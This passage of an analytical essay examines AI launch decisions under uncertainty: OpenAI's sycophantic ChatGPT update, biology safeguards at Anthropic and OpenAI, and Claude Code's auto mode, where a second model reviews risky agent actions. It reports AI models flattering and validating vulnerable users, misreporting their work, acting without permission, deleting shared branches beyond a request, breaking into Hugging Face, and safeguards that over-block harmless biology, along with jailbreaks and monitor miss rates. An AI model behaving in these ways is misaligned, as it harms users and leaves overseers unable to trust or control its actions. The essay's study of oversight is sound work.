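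The reporters also found a problem with the rollback. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and those included GG. An A/B test shows only whether a new version is worse than the current one, so even with a sycophancy metric, comparing HH with GG would have missed whatever had already gone wrong by March. Similarly, when regulators compare each new drug only with the one before, small allowances can add up.

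### Doubts that had to outweigh the numbers

OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite positive evaluations and A/B test results. That wording puts the burden of proof on the testers, because the update would launch unless they had evidence strong enough to outweigh those results.

But those numbers didn't contradict the testers, because a model that flatters can still score well in maths and coding and get plenty of thumbs-up clicks. The testers' impressions were the only evidence on the question they had raised. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, guesses that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. With that many, Lambert argues, it is easy to think they cover everything and to give too little weight to whatever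 they leave out. At Spotify, launching is also the default when a guardrail has no margin, but Spotify has at least measured the harm.

Under an expected-loss rule, even a weak doubt can justify waiting. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a one-in-five chance that the testers had noticed something serious. Delaying the launch would still have had the lower expected loss if a bad launch was more than four times as harmful as a needless delay. A needless delay would have made users wait longer for a modest improvement, while a bad launch changed how the chatbot spoke to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom relied on it for personal advice.

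OpenAI could also have gathered evidence from the testers in a day by showing them 20 pairs of replies, one from each version in random order without labels, and asking which was more flattering. If they had chosen the new version at least 16 times, chance would have been an unlikely explanation, since guessing would produce that result about 0.6 per cent of the time. A more formal test was possible too, since Anthropic, a rival AI company, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

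### How many vulnerable users a small test contains

The flattery was common and visible, and users complained within days. That supports the argument that a launch is a good test when the company can see the damage quickly and undo it. But OpenAI also worried about people in a fragile mental state, a much smaller group. A chatbot that validates everything may make a delusion worse, and the harm may go unreported.

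OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among 500 million weekly users, those shares would be 350,000 and 750,000 people. The estimates cover people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it, and the rates may have been different in April.

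OpenAI called its A/B test small and did not give its size. The table shows how many of these people would be in a test arm of a given size in a week. The last two columns give the power the test would have had to detect an increase in the number with signs of psychosis or mania, if OpenAI had counted them.

| Users per arm | Signs of psychosis or mania | Indicators of suicidal planning | Power to detect a doubling | Power to detect a 20% rise |
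|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 15 | 32% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 35 | 75 | 92% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 150 | over 99% | 20% |
| 500,000 | 350 | 750 | over 99% | 71% |

A test arm of 1,000 people would have had about a 50 per cent chance of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania. A 20 per cent rise in the number of people with these signs would mean 70,000 more people a week across all of ChatGPT. OpenAI would have needed about 620,000 users in each arm to have 80 per cent power to detect that rise.

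These figures also assume that the company can identify the users with the condition, which OpenAI says is difficult when it is so rare. Suppose a classifier finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. With 50,000 users per arm, it would correctly flag 28 people in the control arm and wrongly flag 50. The power to detect a doubling would then fall from 92 to about 54 per cent.

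Counting bad replies to vulnerable people would be more useful, but there would be very few to count. If the update tripled the share of those 35 people who got a dangerously validating answer, from 10 to 30 per cent, the count would rise from about 4 to 11, and the test would miss the change roughly half the time. So a sycophancy metric would have moved the common harm into the "enough data" row, but the rarest and worst consequences would only have moved from unmeasured to measured with too little data.

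Some harms can be measured only with difficult test cases that the company constructs itself. OpenAI now uses sets of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health. In its October 2025 evaluation, a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. A test with 1,000 conversations per model can reliably detect a fall from 92 to 88 per cent. It can't measure how often such conversations go wrong in ordinary use, because OpenAI picks the examples for their difficulty.

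Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are a serious warning about the chatbot, but they cannot show how much harm the April update did, because the update was fully live for only a few days and a list of cases has no comparison group.

### The case against trusting the testers

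Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI closely, said the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. But this case alone does not show that OpenAI should have given its testers a veto. People remember it because the testers were right, and OpenAI has not published how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

False alarms could easily be frequent. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80 per cent of bad updates and 20 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 updates, giving testers a veto would stop 8 of the 10 bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. The veto would be worthwhile only if launching a bad update did more than 2.25 times as much harm as holding back a good one. Lambert notes that models with odd behaviour are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them, which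 is partly why "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky".

Experts also disagree with one another. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether replies to people in distress were desirable, the clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from two people tossing coins. Testers judging the overall feel of a chatbot have a harder task than these clinicians, who were assessing particular replies in their own field.

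Testers may also have tastes that users don't share. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Testers who prefer a reserved chatbot could veto warmth that benefits most people. Lambert raises the possibility that the April update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. A veto would also give testers power over other teams' work without making them accountable for the effects of delay.

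These are good reasons not to treat an impression as proof of harm, but much weaker reasons to launch before checking it. If testers can stop a launch for a few days and must use the time to say what they expect to go wrong and how to measure it, most false alarms will cause little disruption. The decision is harder when nobody can find a way to measure the doubt, and it then still depends on how much the company trusts the people who raised it.

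### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch.

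OpenAI's promise to measure sycophancy is the easiest to check. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published that August, reports sycophancy scores on fixed prompts. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. Part of that gain might reflect the model learning what the graders look for, because OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. But the company also measured sycophancy in a random sample of real replies from early A/B tests, which it had not done in April, and found 69 per cent less among free users and 75 per cent less among paying users.

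In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. In November it released the faster version of GPT-5.1, which it reported had regressed slightly on its offline mental health tests compared with the October model but still did better than the August one. The launch may have been reasonable, but judging whether the regression was small enough to accept requires a margin fixed beforehand as well as a measurement.

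OpenAI faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

By September 2026, OpenAI had made some tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it, a condition for using new models even inside the company. It had also become more careful about clean results. In a correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". (Its precautions against dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, follow a different logic.)

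Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, days or weeks before the planned launch. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was more capable than earlier models but did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission.

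This is good evidence that bad behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, even for a more capable model. It doesn't test the promise about qualitative signals, because here the measurements were bad too. That would take another update with excellent numbers and uneasy testers. No public example of OpenAI holding back such an update had emerged by December 2026, but companies seldom announce the updates they drop, so there may have been some.

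In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for stopping the release but sees a problem in the company making these decisions alone. Jackson argues that governments should assess such models, since every developer has a financial incentive to have the best one on the market. An outside assessor would need the testers' doubts as well as the scores, because in April 2025 the scores alone would have supported launching the GPT-4o update.

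## AI safeguards switched on because danger could not be ruled out, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, a month after OpenAI's sycophantic update, Anthropic released a language model called Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards against helping people obtain biological weapons. Anthropic added them because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give dangerous help, though it had not established that the model could. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own. In both cases inconclusive evidence counted against the product, as it does in a non-inferiority test, but the companies still launched the products, with restrictions.

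### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Every earlier model had run under the baseline, ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the version of the policy then in force, Anthropic could release a model with only the baseline safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from that threshold. As Anthropic explained in its announcement, it must therefore apply ASL-3 to any model it has not yet determined to be far enough below the threshold.

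This reverses the burden of proof in an inferiority test, because a company that tests too little has to add safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, distinguishes two kinds of test. If a model does badly on a "rule-out" evaluation, Anthropic can be confident that the model is below the threshold. A "rule-in" evaluation is harder to pass, and a model that passes has probably crossed the threshold. Most of the company's tests were rule-out evaluations, because rule-in evaluations usually need trials with people and are much harder to run.

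A score between the two bars is inconclusive. For two long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic set the rule-out bar at 50 per cent and the rule-in bar at 80 per cent. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one task and 72 per cent on the other. Other results were less worrying. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the threshold of 27.

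### A trial with eight to ten people per group

The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic measured "uplift", the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. It considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and significantly higher at 5 or more. The intervals in the table are rough calculations that treat each ± figure as a 95 per cent interval.

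| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 1.4 to 4.4 |

A ± of 13 points corresponds to a standard error of about 6.6 points. Dividing each standard error by its group's average gives the standard error of the log ratio, and for Opus 4 the interval follows:

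$$SE \approx \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{6.6}{25}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{6.6}{63}\right)^2}=0.285, \qquad e^{\,0.928 \,\pm\, 1.96\times 0.285} = 1.4 \text{ to } 4.4$$

The interval is about 1.8 to 3.6 if the ± figures are the spread of individual scores, and about 0.8 to 7.6 if they are standard errors. Both intervals include 2.8.

The estimate for Opus 4 was therefore below 2.8, and a company that looked only at estimates would have passed the model. Anthropic judged the result close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. That was the right reading of so small a trial. Anthropic would have needed about 270 people in each group to bring the upper end of the interval below 2.8 with the same averages.

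The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was less useful because no result could have reached it. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore help to rule out danger, but it had almost no chance of confirming it under Anthropic's thresholds.

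Sonnet 4 is a harder case for the policy. Its interval also extends past 2.8 on the first reading of the ± figures, and it scored 55 and 64 per cent on the virology tasks, above the rule-out bar on both. Yet Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out the need for ASL-3 and released Sonnet 4 under the baseline. It relied on the evidence as a whole, including the finding by biosecurity specialists that the model was similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The decision may well have been correct, but it shows that "ruled out" was already partly a matter of judgement in 2025.

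It is also unclear how much the trial shows about real attacks. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and Anthropic concedes that written plans are a much weaker test than real attempts, which also need materials, persistence and practical skill. After the launch, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI asked whether such evaluations measure the risk of amateurs developing weapons at all. These doubts support releasing the model without restrictions only if the company needs proof of danger before it adds safeguards.

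### What changed at the launch

After Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed some improvement on the same kinds of task, Anthropic decided to apply stricter safeguards to its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. Separate AI models called classifiers screen users' prompts and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Slower systems check conversations afterwards, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the protections. The company also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it without safeguards.

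Anthropic continued to evaluate Opus 4 and said it might remove these measures if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Because the safeguards were ready, switching them on burdened the company much less than delaying the launch would have. A rule that required cancelling a product after every inconclusive test would be far harder to follow.

A company that switches on a safeguard also needs evidence that it works. Anthropic's testers and paid jailbreak hunters found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company identified fixes. Finding no more jailbreaks after that is evidence of safety only to the extent that people searched hard enough to find any that remained. Anthropic acknowledged that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

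### OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, also uses thresholds. A model with "High" ability in biology is one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, the company admitted that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent had crossed this line. It treated the agent as High anyway. (Ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong product, were a separate concern.)

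OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements can add up to a large one. Its previous models had been close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. If the company had checked only whether each model was much more dangerous than the last, it could have crossed the threshold without noticing a large increase.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and automatically monitored all its traffic. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 that August.

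OpenAI was less careful about the burden of proof when it tested the safeguards. It gave people without a biology background two hour-long quizzes on biological threats. They could use the agent for one quiz, and only search engines and similar resources for the other. These are the average scores, with rough intervals for the differences.

| | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference in points | 95% interval |
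|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subject | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 | −3 to +15 |
| Second subject | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 | −13 to +11 |

Unusually for an AI company, OpenAI stated that the study had the power to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, or about 14 points on the first subject. OpenAI then tested whether the agent's effect was significantly larger than that. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, and it concluded that the agent had no large effect.

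Failing to prove that an effect is large does not show that it is small. If the estimated effect had been exactly 0.6, the p-value would have been 0.5, which is also non-significant. OpenAI's numbers do support its conclusion, however. In a one-sided test, a p-value of 0.95 in one direction is 0.05 in the other, so a test that started from the assumption of a large effect would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The second result is convincing, but the first is borderline, and its interval extends to a gain of 15 points.

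Later in the same document, OpenAI writes that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift" and uses this to argue that users would struggle to piece together dangerous information from harmless-looking answers. That claims more than the study found, because on the first subject the study had only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one OpenAI had planned for.

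### The cost to legitimate users

A scientist working on a vaccine may ask the same questions as someone planning an attack, so safeguards like these sometimes block people doing useful work. OpenAI set its monitors to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. On a difficult test set, the second of its two monitors caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material, but 35 per cent of what it flagged was safe. Expert testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about harmless biology.

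The share of blocked conversations that are harmless is probably higher in everyday use, where dangerous requests are rare. For example, a monitor might catch 84 per cent of dangerous biology conversations and wrongly block one harmless conversation in 1,000. If one biology conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, the monitor would block about 8 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones out of every 100,000.

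Both companies respond by narrowing the restrictions. Anthropic offers exemptions to vetted organisations, and expected false alarms to affect only a small part of its traffic. OpenAI planned a similar scheme for biodefence and the life sciences. But vetting favours established institutions, so independent researchers may still be blocked.

Whether the safeguards are worth their cost depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. Suppose they cost $50 million a year in computing and lost work, and halve the chance of an attack that would cost $50 billion. They are worth having if the chance of such an attack without them is above 1 in 500 a year. Neither company's trial can show whether the true risk is above or below that figure. When the possible loss is so much larger than the cost of the safeguards, it is reasonable to act without definitive evidence, as long as the safeguards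 do reduce the risk.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

AI companies write their own safety policies and can amend them, whereas Spotify's teams can't loosen a shared margin after seeing the results. In April 2025, OpenAI began allowing the release of "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, having previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. On 14 May 2025, the month of the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from many users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model hardly changed the risk.

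The larger change came in 2026. By then Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests. In explaining its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which it can no longer argue strongly that a model's risks are low, but the tests don't show that they are high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Anthropic (2026) had also reported that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for dangers from automated AI research.

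A rule-out standard is still clear in this situation, since the safeguards stay on. But Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies or governments to act. It also expected that one company might not be able to provide the safeguards for more capable models alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the original biological threat. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely, which still puts the burden of proof on the developer. However, Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. In regular risk reports, it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its chief executive and a designated safety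 officer make the final decision. Its promise to delay is firmer if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own.

Anthropic has moved from a rule about ruling out danger towards an overall judgement that keeps some of the old rule. Its reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company won't follow. That is a fair defence of admitting the problem, but it doesn't restore the protection that a fixed commitment gave, and such a commitment was supposed to resist competitive pressure.

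In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. It tightened security and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that further tests showed the model had crossed the threshold. If the company had waited for proof, work with the model would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks. This is a single example, and companies have less reason to publicise precautions that prove unnecessary.

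The precaution also went further than the one for ChatGPT agent, because it restricted work inside the company. The Astra results and a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model led the company to slow its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and monitoring that adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covers.

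OpenAI then began rewriting its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection that contain models during research, test their alignment before internal use, and guard against misuse after release. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is moving towards a broad argument about safety, but it is asking for that argument earlier, during training.

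### Who judges the evidence

At both companies, the people who judge the safety argument work for the developer. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of that product's launch, adds that outsiders have essentially no way to disprove a claim that OpenAI has met its security standard.

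The companies let outsiders see some of the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them before launch. Anthropic had Deloitte grade its trial, and Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with a trial of this kind. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a published outside review only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for a review. These checks make it harder to hide a bad result, but each company still decides whether to launch.

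State laws have so far added disclosure duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California also protects whistleblowers, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

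Neither law requires developers to prove to the state that a model is safe before releasing it, whereas the FDA required drug companies to show that heart risk was below a numerical limit. Developers must publish a framework, but it may weigh risks against benefits rather than require that danger be ruled out. They can also put stricter commitments in documents separate from those they write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them.

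Publication lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its rules. Incident reports can warn other developers, but only after something has gone wrong, which is late if the harm is catastrophic. Anthropic's 2026 policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

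## Letting coding agents act without asking, 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic made roughly the change that the company in the assistant example wanted to make. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and by default it had asked the user first. In the new "auto mode", a second AI model reviews risky actions instead, and the agent mostly carries on without asking. Anthropic published the error rates of this check. Whether auto mode is safer than asking, given those rates, depends on how carefully people had been reading the requests it replaced.

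### How people treated the approval requests

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9 per cent of them.

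Other signs of fatigue are more convincing. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they did push back when the question seemed worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. Resilient Cyber, describing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by the time they had run 750 sessions. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes a rival agent, GitHub Copilot, stopping for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another.

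In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits files inside the project without review, since programmers can usually undo such edits. A check covers riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass re-examines whatever the first flagged. If the check blocks an action, Claude Code looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

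The check is mainly meant to stop what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user wanted. In one incident the company logged, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it started deleting the shared copies on the server.

### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published rates for both passes together.

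| What the check got wrong | Cases | First pass alone | Both passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a real overeager action | 52 | 6.6% | 17% | 9 to 30% |
| Missed an artificial data leak | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4 to 7.3% |
| Blocked an ordinary action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3 to 0.5% |

Anthropic gave percentages but not the number of misses. Nine is the only number of misses out of 52 that rounds to 17 per cent, but no whole number gives the 6.6 per cent for the first pass (three would be 5.8 per cent and four 7.7). The rates may be averages over several runs, in which case the first interval is only a rough guide.

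Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three but also the least precise. Real cases are scarce, and the set is selective, because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. Some of the 52 are actions that an employee had refused to approve. The human reviewer was right by definition in those cases, so they can't show that the check does better than a person.

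The company also used the 52 cases to tune the first pass and to compare designs, so the 17 per cent may slightly understate the miss rate. Bing's relevance team avoided this problem by counting only a fresh test of the final version. The choice of cases can matter more than their number. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing of auto mode in which the miss rate was as high as 81 per cent.

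None of these figures measures the rate of harm per session. If the agent attempts something dangerous in one session in 1,000, a 17 per cent miss rate lets a dangerous action through about once in 5,800 sessions. If it attempts one in every 50 sessions, a dangerous action gets through about once in 290. Anthropic hasn't published how often the agent attempts dangerous actions.

### Safer than which user?

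The table compares auto mode with three kinds of user. The 86 per cent comes from an experiment described below, and the 2 per cent for a careful reader is an assumption. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in auto mode's rate.

| What the user did before | Dangerous actions that went ahead | Risk ratio with auto mode | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched approval off | 100% | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
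| Approved nearly everything | 86% | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.34 |
| Read every request carefully | 2% | 8.7 | 4.7 to 15 |

So the same 52 cases show a large improvement for the first two users and a large deterioration for the third. More data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which row applies. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip approvals and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

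At that stage auto mode was opt-in, and Anthropic aimed it mainly at people who would otherwise have switched approval off. For them, 52 cases were plenty, because even a 30 per cent miss rate is far better than no check. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. A new default mostly affects people who have never changed the setting, and they had still been approving requests one at a time, so the relevant comparison moved from the first row of the table to the other two.

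Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Testers were also less likely to block the command later in a session. About 17 per cent blocked it early on, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

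This is strong evidence about people clicking through requests, but weaker evidence about an engineer guarding a live database. The testers worked in an artificial environment, on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic reports no results for reviewers told to look out for danger, and it doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only 30, auto mode's result would be based on closer to 30 independent cases than 1,053.

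Even so, the new default probably reduces the total number of accidents. If careful readers miss 2 per cent of dangerous actions and everyone else misses 86 per cent, moving them all to a check that misses 17 per cent would increase the total only if careful readers faced more than about 82 per cent of the dangerous actions. But for a careful reader who didn't notice the new default, a dangerous action would be nearly nine times as likely to get through as before.

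Such people may also have the most to lose. If the agent attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 sessions, switching from careful reading to auto mode adds about $15 of expected damage per session when an accident costs $100,000, and 15 cents when it costs $1,000. Ten minutes of anyone's time is worth more than 15 cents, but it may well be worth spending ten minutes reading requests to avoid $15 of damage. Anthropic still advises manual review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand for that kind of work.

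### What Anthropic published about harm in use

A miss rate on test cases is only a guide to how much damage people suffer. To measure that damage, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm that was graded 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

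The risk ratio is 0.38, but the company didn't publish the number of sessions, which determines how precise that estimate is. With 100 sessions in each group, the confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, it would run from about 0.24 to 0.61.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. That could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and contain more actions. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. People also chose their own mode, and those who picked auto mode may have had safer work to do, so the comparison is encouraging but can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

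A randomised test of the default would have avoided most of these problems. Anthropic could have made auto mode the default for a random half of the eligible accounts for a month, then compared serious harm between the two halves across all sessions, including those of people who switched back. It has published no such comparison.

### What a margin and a price would have added

In August, Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. This is a non-inferiority question, and the company accepted the burden of proof by running an experiment to answer it. It didn't publish a margin, but this hardly matters for the 1,053 testers because auto mode did so much better that it would have passed any reasonable margin.

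A margin would have been more useful where there was little evidence. Suppose Anthropic had decided in March that the check must miss fewer than 25 per cent of real overeager actions. With 52 cases, the interval reaches 30 per cent, so auto mode would have failed. With about 120 cases and the same miss rate, it would have passed. Anthropic could still have offered auto mode to people who skip approvals, while making clear that the evidence for everyone else was incomplete.

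The company also made a trade-off between two kinds of error, which a loss function would have made explicit. Adding the second pass cut wrong blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raised misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent. If one of 10,000 actions is dangerous, the second pass prevents about 810 wrong blocks and raises the chance of missing the dangerous action by about 10 percentage points. It is therefore worth having if a miss is less than about 7,800 times as bad as a wrong block.

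Anthropic says a wrong block leads to a single retry. If a retry costs one cent, the second pass is worthwhile only if the average miss costs less than $78, which seems low for actions such as deleting shared work. If only one action in a million is dangerous, the limit rises to $7,800. The choice may well be right, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how common dangerous actions are and how much a typical one costs.

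### What other companies published

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it denied 90.3 per cent of artificial overeager actions and so missed 9.7 per cent. They don't give the number of cases. With about 100, the confidence interval for the miss rate would be 5 to 17 per cent, and with 1,000 it would be 8 to 12 per cent. The miss rate is lower than auto mode's 17 per cent, but artificial cases may be easier to catch than real ones, as they were in Anthropic's own tests. With Auto-review, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

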